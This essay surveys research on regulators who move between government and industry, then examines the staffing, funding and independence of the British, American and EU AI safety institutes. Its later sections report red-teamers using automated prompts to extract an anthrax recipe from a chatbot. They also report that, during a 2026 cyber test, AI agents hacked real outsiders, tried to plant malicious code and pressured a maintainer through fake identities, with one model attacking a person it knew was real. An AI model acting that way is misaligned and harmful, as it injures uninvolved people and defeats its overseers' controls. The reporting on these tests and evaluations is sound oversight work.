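There is no good statistical test of whether borrowed experts in any of the four programs favored their old employers. Researchers have had more success with career regulators, because they can often match a named official's decisions with the jobs that official held before and afterwards. Most of this research covers officials who leave an agency for industry. The smaller body of research on officials who arrive from industry is a closer guide to borrowed experts, who come from outside and often go back.

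### Patent examiners who join law firms

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant patents. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

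The patent office sends each application to a specialist unit and assigns it to an examiner there more or less at random, so an examiner can't easily choose the strong applications from a firm she likes. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated her future employer with how she treated other firms, allowing for some firms doing better with all examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant 68 to 71 of every 100 from her future employer.

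An examiner who was generous to her future employer might have liked the firm's work and joined it for that reason, with no thought of a job when she made her decisions. Several results make this less likely. Departing examiners were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code that never hired them. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. Examiners also tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who left had been lenient toward firms in that area, while those who stayed at the patent office had not. Liking a firm's work is unlikely to explain that pattern, because examiners chose their universities long before they saw any firm's applications.

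Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker inventions. Supervisors were supposed to review junior examiners' work but had little time to do so.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found no proof of explicit deals between patent examiners and the firms that later hired them, and they don't recommend banning such moves. A ban could make it harder for the patent office to recruit examiners and could reduce the effort examiners put in. Their data can't show whether those harms would outweigh the benefit of less lenient examination.

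### SEC lawyers who join the defense

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. The study followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages, whether prosecutors also brought a criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

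Overall, the lawyers who left for law firms had been about as tough as their colleagues, but those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher. Compared with lawyers whose new firms ranked in the middle for SEC caseload, those whose firms ranked at the 75th percentile had cases with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This fits Che's idea that regulators can show future employers their ability by being strict.

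There were exceptions. Among SEC lawyers who later joined these specialist firms, those at the Washington headquarters were less likely to have a criminal case brought alongside their own. Damages were also lower when the defense firm employed many former SEC lawyers.

The study's main weakness is that its data start when the SEC files a lawsuit, so they would miss any favor a lawyer did before then. Suppose two lawyers each investigate ten companies, which deserve to pay $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. One sues all ten and wins an average of $5.5 million. The other drops the five smallest cases and wins an average of $8 million. The second lawyer looks 45 percent tougher, although he let five companies go and collected $15 million less. deHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly by looking at cases with so much press coverage that the SEC could hardly have dropped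 them. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were no softer in those cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out favors in cases the press didn't cover.

The SEC study also could not test the kind of favor the patent study measured, because none of the 336 lawyers joined a firm he or she had litigated against.

### Movement in banking, and the salary threshold

Amit Seru, David Lucca and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. PBS reported that regulators left for banks mostly when the economy was booming, much as workers move in other industries. They also left in greater numbers when enforcement was intense. If banks were hiring regulators as a reward for leniency, one might expect fewer to leave at such times. But a bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who understand the rules, so it may hire more of them then, whatever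 they did in office. The researchers knew where people went but could not link a bank's job offer to how an individual regulator had treated that bank.

Federal employees seem to think about industry jobs before they leave government. Once their base salary passes a certain threshold, they face restrictions on what they may do after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found in federal payroll records that an unusual number of salaries sit just below that threshold. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some regulators were apparently willing to give up a raise to avoid the restrictions.

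The same researchers estimated the effects of changing the restrictions. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the paper, removing them all would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs. It would raise the supply of federal workers by only 0.07 percent, while tightening the restrictions would lower it by 0.14 percent. These small changes are evidence against the claim that such limits drive people away from government. But the estimates come from a model, and they count workers without measuring their ability, so an agency could lose its five best engineers without any visible change in these figures.

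### What companies get from former officials

A company may want a former official because she did it a favor, because she knows the rules, or because her old colleagues will take her calls. In *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio tried to separate these motives using the careers of 420,153 people who held top jobs at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018. About half of the companies had at least one person in these jobs who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies.

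When a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74 to 87 percent, compared with three or more years before the appointment. Appointing someone who had left earlier made no difference. Contacts and up-to-date knowledge would lose value in the years after someone leaves an agency, but a favor done in office should not.

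After the appointment, companies were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were 24 percent larger. These results came mainly from simple contracts, so complicated work doesn't explain them.

A company may hire a former official because it already expects more business with her agency, and the data contain a hint of this. The company was already 75 percent more likely to get a contract in the year before she arrived. This could also mean that she had rewarded the company in advance, but Emery and Faccio doubt that because the early increase wasn't linked to the most powerful officials, who had the most to offer.

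Recent contacts also seem to help at the SEC, whose staff write to companies with questions about their financial filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32 percent lower odds of amending a filing after such a letter. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the result. Their contacts seem a likelier explanation than skill at answering the letters, which should not fade within a few years.

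Sophia Shive and Margaret Forster found that hiring former regulators benefited the public. Of the 994 financial companies they studied, 31 percent had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Companies became less risky after appointing one, partly because they did more to manage their risks. However, a bank that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator for that reason, so the appointment may not have caused the drop in risk.

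### Officials who arrive from industry

The best evidence on the habits that officials bring from earlier jobs also comes from the SEC. Most of the SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements used to work for one of the Big Four, the accounting firms that audit most public companies. A former Deloitte accountant may therefore review a company whose statements Deloitte approved. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) covers the careers of more than 250 of these accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews.

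The researchers focused on statements that companies later had to correct, since a careful review could have caught the error. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that teams with no ties to the auditor caught the error 32 percent of the time, while teams with a reviewer from the same accounting firm caught it 16 to 19 percent of the time. The working paper had reported a smaller but still large relative difference of about 30 percent. Reviewers with ties asked fewer questions about the parts that later proved wrong and accepted companies' answers more readily.

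These accountants no longer worked for the firm or received pay from it, and they had never worked for the company under review. Toynbee suspects the effect is unconscious. It was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. This is close to what Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts. Another possibility is that people trained at the same firm have the same blind spots, so the reviewer misses what the auditor missed without feeling any loyalty. The study also includes only errors that eventually came to light.

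Other studies find little or no effect. deHaan and colleagues had earlier career data for 195 lawyer-case pairings. In the 141 where the lawyer had come from a private law firm, the results were about the same as in the rest. William Gormley found in 1979 that hiring from the broadcasting industry at the Federal Communications Commission was associated with more decisions in broadcasters' favor. Jeffrey Cohen extended his work in 1986 but found that a commissioner's industry background was unimportant in explaining votes.

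In *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, Katic (2015) used the careers of every commissioner at 17 independent commissions between 1887 and 2000 to examine why agencies hire from industry. She found evidence that commissions do so to learn how to regulate the industry and to win its support for new rules. She did not measure how the people they hired voted.

Katic's separate study of the Department of Agriculture, covering 1995 to 2010, did look at decisions. Companies with ties to its officials received better treatment on genetically modified crops while the official was still in office, but lost that advantage once he had joined the company. Emery and Faccio found the reverse for contracts. The companies in Katic's study also tended to have poor records with the regulator before they formed these ties, so a simple comparison with other companies is misleading.

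### Agency heads who have worked on both sides

Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before taking the top job, and 64 percent moved there afterwards. Agencies took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year under a "revolving-door" head, and the dollar value of those actions was 486 percent higher. A few very large settlements can greatly change the dollar figure, so the number of actions is probably the better guide.

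These heads also issued more rules, and their rules were 45 to 60 percent more likely to be more complex than average. They may have known the subject in more detail. The pattern also fits Brezis's idea of bureaucratic capital, since complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable.

*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) defines a revolving-door regulator as someone who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the post, so it is impossible to tell whether past experience or future ambition explains how these regulators differ from others. The definition also counts any private employer, including ones the agency never regulated. In addition, a president who wants a more active agency may pick an experienced corporate lawyer to run it, and the agency might have become more active under anyone the president chose.

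Investors seem to think that a company gains when one of its own people enters government. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) studied Senate-confirmed appointments to the Defense Department under six administrations. Share prices rose at companies with ties to the appointee but not at their close competitors. Investors therefore seem to have expected an advantage specific to the connected company, because an appointee who simply shared the industry's outlook would have helped its competitors too. They may have been wrong, or they may have expected only that the company would have better information about what the department wanted to buy.

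### Separating expertise from bias

Committees of working scientists score each grant application to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The economist Danielle Li found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that these reviewers are better informed about work close to their own and also biased toward it.

Her design relies on the two having different effects on good and bad applications. A biased reviewer helps every applicant in her own field, but an expert reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the weak ones, because she can tell which is which. The chance of funding can be written as

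P = a + bQ + cR + d(R × Q)

where Q is the application's quality compared with the average, and R is 1 if a reviewer works in the same area and 0 if not. The bias is c, which raises the chance at every level of quality. The expertise is d, which makes quality count for more. With invented numbers, where weak applications have a Q of −1 and strong ones a Q of 1, the chances might look like this:

| Reviewers | Weak application | Strong application |
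|---|---|---|
| Nobody from the same area | 10% | 30% |
| Bias only | 15% | 35% |
| Expertise only | 5% | 35% |
| Both | 10% | 40% |

In the last row, the bias and the expertise cancel out for the weak applicant, so someone who looked only at weak applications would conclude that related reviewers make no difference.

To estimate these effects, Li needed to know the quality of both rejected and successful applications. Scientists usually apply to the NIH with nearly finished research, so they often publish it even if they are turned down. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to papers the same scientists published soon afterwards, and used citations to those papers to measure quality.

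Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if he had cited the applicant in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favoritism with merit. Li therefore compared the effect of permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms, with that of temporary members, who have less influence. Suppose two permanent members of a committee have cited applicant A and two temporary members have cited applicant B. The two applicants are probably about equally good, so if A does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers who cited her have more influence.

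Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. With such reviewers, the link between an application's quality and the committee's decision was also over 50 percent stronger. In the draft, Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The published estimate is around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), so the benefit of the reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

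Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here, because scientists in a close-knit field cite each other, and some of the apparent quality may reflect the same favoritism. Li also warned that a system that favors insiders may discourage newcomers from entering a field, a loss that her 3 percent figure does not include.

Experts don't always favor their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers scored anonymous applications more harshly when the work was close to their own, perhaps because they saw more of its faults. When reviewers know the applicants' names, as they did at the NIH, acquaintance can lead them to give higher scores.

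Li's result does not justify letting NSF rotators handle their own universities' proposals. The reviewers Li studied shared a research interest with the applicant, which gave them useful knowledge. A shared employer creates a financial interest and probably provides much less knowledge. Those reviewers also sat on committees of 25 to 50 people, while a single NSF program director makes the recommendation.

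### Why the findings seem to conflict

Researchers measured different decisions, and officials had very different chances to help a particular company.

| Study | Decision | Could the official help one named company? | Could outsiders notice a favor? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Granting a patent | Yes | Seldom | More lenient to future employers |
| deHaan and colleagues | Damages and charges in a lawsuit | Rarely, since no lawyer joined an opponent | Yes, the cases were public | Tougher if bound for specialist defense firms |
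| Kubic and colleagues | Checking financial statements | Yes, through the old firm's clients | Only if the error came out later | Fewer errors caught |
| Duchin and colleagues | An agency's enforcement and rules as a whole | Not visible in agency totals | Partly | More enforcement and more rules |
| Li | Scoring grant applications | Yes, a named scientist | Seldom, since scores are secret | Both biased and better informed |

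Officials are lenient mostly when they make many small decisions about specific companies and nobody looks closely at any one decision. The evidence of toughness comes from public lawsuits and agency totals. A lawyer who accepts a weak settlement in a public case damages her own reputation, but a patent examiner risks almost nothing by approving one doubtful application.

Elisabeth Kempf studied 245 analysts at Moody's, a private company that rates the safety of bonds. On average, investment banks hired the more accurate analysts, not the more lenient ones. But an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. An official can therefore build a general reputation for skill and still do favors for one company, which an agency would miss if it checked only her average strictness.

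Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that 38 percent of state insurance commissioners went into the insurance industry after their terms between 2000 and 2018, and that those who did had supervised insurers' finances more leniently. Commissioners are prominent officials, so visibility doesn't fully explain how strict regulators are. Each commissioner oversees one industry and deals with the same companies year after year, the situation that worried De Chiara and Schwarz. Commissioners were stricter where the law limited their later jobs in the industry.

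### What selection hides

No researcher has assigned people at random to careers in government or industry, so people who move may differ from those who stay in ways the data don't record. The results of deHaan and colleagues held up when they adjusted for lawyers' education, experience and estimated likelihood of leaving. But an able lawyer may both win bigger cases and attract better offers, and a degree from a famous law school measures only part of her ability. The same problem applies to companies, since those that hire former officials often have unusual plans or problems.

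The patent study has better evidence because the patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not control who became an examiner or who left, but they could see how the same examiner handled similar applications from different firms. They also had data on both rejections and grants. I think this makes it the strongest of the studies on officials who leave, although it covers only junior staff in one agency, and patent review may differ from safety inspection in many ways.

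Agencies that borrow experts could produce similar evidence. An agency could randomly assign cases to borrowed and permanent staff, except where the law requires recusal, and later compare how each group treated the borrowed experts' industry. It would also need to record the cases that staff closed without taking action, which the SEC data do not cover.

### Short terms and fresh loyalties

None of these researchers followed people on loan, but the SEC accountants were most lenient toward their old firms' clients in their first three to five years. Borrowed experts in the peacetime programs seldom stay longer than four years. If the SEC pattern applies to them, they will spend most or all of their service in the period when their old ties are strongest. A permanent hire with the same background would have time to become more independent.

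The SEC seems to have known about the problem. Its new accountants had only a 3 percent chance of reviewing a company that their old firm had audited. In their second year the chance rose to 25 percent, about what random assignment among four large auditors would produce. An agency could screen borrowed experts this way for their whole term, but it would have fewer people free to do the work.

The patent examiners had to guess which firms might hire them, but borrowed experts often have a job to return to. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a New York Times investigation of tax lawyers who left Big Four firms for the Treasury Department. They drafted regulations that benefited their former clients, then returned to their old firms with promotions and higher pay. The newspaper looked for such cases, so its report can't show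 how common they are.

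## AI safety institutes: who staffs them and whom they answer to

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Its testers need to know how companies train these models and how users get around the safeguards. Most of the people who know this best have worked for one of a few companies. The institutes therefore have much the same problem as the SEC's accounting reviewers, who came from four audit firms and then checked those firms' clients.

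Britain and the United States announced institutes in November 2023, and the European Union set up its AI Office in early 2024. Only the European office can enforce a law against the companies whose models it examines.

| | UK AI Security Institute | American center (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department | European Commission |
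| How it gets models | Companies volunteer them | Voluntary agreements with five companies | The Commission can demand access |
| Can it punish a company? | No | No | The Commission can impose fines |
| Who could stop it publishing? | Ministers | Commerce Department and White House | The Commission's leadership |

### What the British staff gave up

The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. Part of the staff's work is *red teaming*, attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In one session, a chatbot refused to explain how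 to make anthrax, so four testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. The institute reports such weaknesses to the company that made the model, which tries to fix them.

Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down packages worth millions. An engineer who gives up $2 million a year to spend two years at the institute loses about $3.6 million. That engineer's industry pay is about ten times the institute's, whereas Donald Nelson's executives earned several times a government salary in industry. People who accept that loss probably care about the work, which should make them harder to influence with money. They may also expect the companies to want them back, and some call their time there a "tour of duty".

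Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. Hogarth's stake would have grown by less, because issuing new shares dilutes early investors, but the sale still cost him a great deal. Edward Deeds, by contrast, had only put his shares in his wife's name. Hogarth's sale ended his financial interest in Anthropic's success, but it could not change the good opinion of the company that presumably led him to invest.

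### Access by invitation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot license a model, order a company to change one or demand to see one. Companies do not tell it how they train their best models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading American laboratories had not let the institute test models before release, although their leaders had welcomed the idea at the British government's summit five months earlier.

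Access has improved since then. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would misbehave given the chance. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

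Companies describe a new model's tests in a document usually called a *system card*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The cards are an imperfect measure of either institute's work because the companies decide what goes into them, though a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

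Ministers control the institute's remit. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its leaders also have close ties to the government. Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, is a former senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer credits such links for the institute's influence on other departments. They could also make it harder for the institute to publish something that embarrassed ministers, but no known case has tested this.

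### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts to hack outsiders.

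The institute published its first account on August 4, about a week after the test. Its researchers did not yet know when, or to what extent, the agent had understood that its targets were real. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, so a defender of the companies could have blamed the test.

The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, weakened that defense. The institute replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

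The British institute's October report named the model, stated its conclusion plainly and disclosed a failure in the institute's own safety precautions. The American center has published no comparable report since it stopped releasing findings on American models. But the October report was a fairly easy test of the British institute's independence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the company had already disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30, and in October the company published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model takes little risk by publishing a finding the company accepts. A finding that the company disputed or had asked the institute to withhold would be a harder test. If there has been such a finding, it would be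 among the work that the institute shares only with certain agencies and companies.

### The American center's first hires

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the government to start testing AI, and the Commerce Department placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that sets measurement standards. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a White House economic adviser. In April 2024 the department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people want, then founded a nonprofit research group.

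The month before, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if the institute hired Christiano. They feared for the institute's objectivity mostly because of his closeness to *effective altruism*, not because of OpenAI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members often worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. This is what Kwak calls cultural capture, but by a movement instead of an industry, and ethics forms would not reveal it.

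The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traced the pay of Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser on loan from Georgetown University. His research center there had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his White House work, and the complaint is about whom the administration knew and listened to.

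The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been justified as national security for too long. He wanted more attention to what commercial AI could achieve, while the center continued to test for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

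The center's mission now combines testing with promotion, though less directly than the Atomic Energy Commission's did. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the government. The center evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore has a duty to resist some rules that Europe's AI Office may want to enforce.

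### Agreements with five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center can examine models before their public release, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. With full safeguards in place, testers would learn mostly how well the safeguards worked and less about what the model could do. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

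The government had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the new administration's instructions, and Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) interpreted the agreements together as a sharp turn toward oversight. But no company has to sign, and Transformer notes that nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally required to act on the center's findings.

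The center also has little money, about $15 million in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that total, and the Associated Press at about eight times the $10 million from Congress, which implies roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

### Four days in April

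In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He left within days (four, according to Transformer). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

Mitchell (2026) gives a milder version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative Daily Signal. Mitchell writes that Burns was still in the hiring process when the department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave the center, then corrected this. The accounts agree that the government chose him and quickly changed its mind.

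Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the secretary of war had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. If the Post is right, the White House was worried about having someone from Anthropic in the job, rather than about Burns going easy on his old employer's product.

To prevent conflicts of interest, a government-wide ethics regulation generally requires new officials to stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. This rule would have worked for a junior tester, but Burns would have been running a center whose longest-standing partners were OpenAI and Anthropic. Stepping aside from Anthropic matters alone would have kept him out of some of the center's most important work.

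His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and had no known ties to the AI companies. Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow in the coming weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head, and in November it still had no permanent director.

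### The reports stop

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with researchers. Senator Budd's office (2026) summarized that process in a letter to the White House.

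A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. The officials worried that people could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

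Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that its findings helped researchers and showed businesses which Chinese models to avoid.

The halt was not complete. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It compares the model's hacking ability with an American model's and reports that the Chinese model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. So the administration did not consider every finding about hacking too dangerous to publish. It may have reasoned that a report on a model anyone can download reveals little, while a report on an unreleased American model might alert attackers to upcoming capabilities. But it would have made the same choice if it wanted to embarrass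 Chinese companies and spare American ones, so the July report does not show which motive it had.

The center also had little say in the biggest decisions about AI that summer. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to take them offline. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* names Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff and an economic aide as the people with influence at the time. Fall held technical meetings. His staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the outcome.

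### Closer to the White House

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department (2026) says the new term better captures the technology's promise. By October the center had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On October 12 The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross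 and Kratsios to help manage the center.

On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions for people still at the center. Critics worried that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought the center might gain influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said the president had formally established a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

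Both predictions could come true. The center's findings might have more influence inside the White House while the public sees fewer of them. The US Digital Service's closeness to the president gave it influence but did not protect it from him.

The public can't see the testing rules either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration settled its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

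OpenAI has asked the government to give the center more money and support. Stigler would have wanted to know how a stronger examiner would benefit the company. OpenAI might gain protection from fifty different sets of state rules, or a respected test result to show its customers. It might also just want competent testing, and the request alone is not enough to tell what motivated it.

In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Neither proposal had become law by the summer. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department altogether, because that department's main mission is economic growth. Transformer, which favors a stronger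 center, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

### Europe's AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its maker must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

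The AI Office supervises compliance with these duties for the European Commission, which can demand documents, examine a model through its interface or its source code, order changes and take a model off the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to let it examine a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

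The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It recruits under EU staff rules, so its engineers earn civil service pay. EU officials need permission to accept outside payments. For two years after leaving, they must report any new job, and the Commission can forbid it if it conflicts with their old duties.

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Independence may be hard to define when so many specialists have worked for one of the companies or hope to. The Commission's leaders decide on fines, so a trade dispute with Washington could make them more cautious, even though the Office's staff have no stake in the outcome.

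### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, nearly the same access as its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that regulators keep inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

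OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It let in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Goodfire is a private company whose investors include Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company can check things a government tester cannot. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests run by a contractor, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. An initial scan found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed them and found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Anyone without access to those records has to trust both this result and the decision to have Claude look for misconduct by Claude. An embedded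 evaluator could check the result by reading a sample of the transcripts.

METR has less secure access than a bank examiner. The examiner works for the government under a law that requires the bank to admit her, while METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement. Bank supervisors are nonetheless Kwak's main example of cultural capture. Federal law bars a senior examiner from taking a job at the bank for a year after leaving the agency. Companies and evaluators could write the same restriction into their agreements, along with a limit on how long any one evaluator works with a company.

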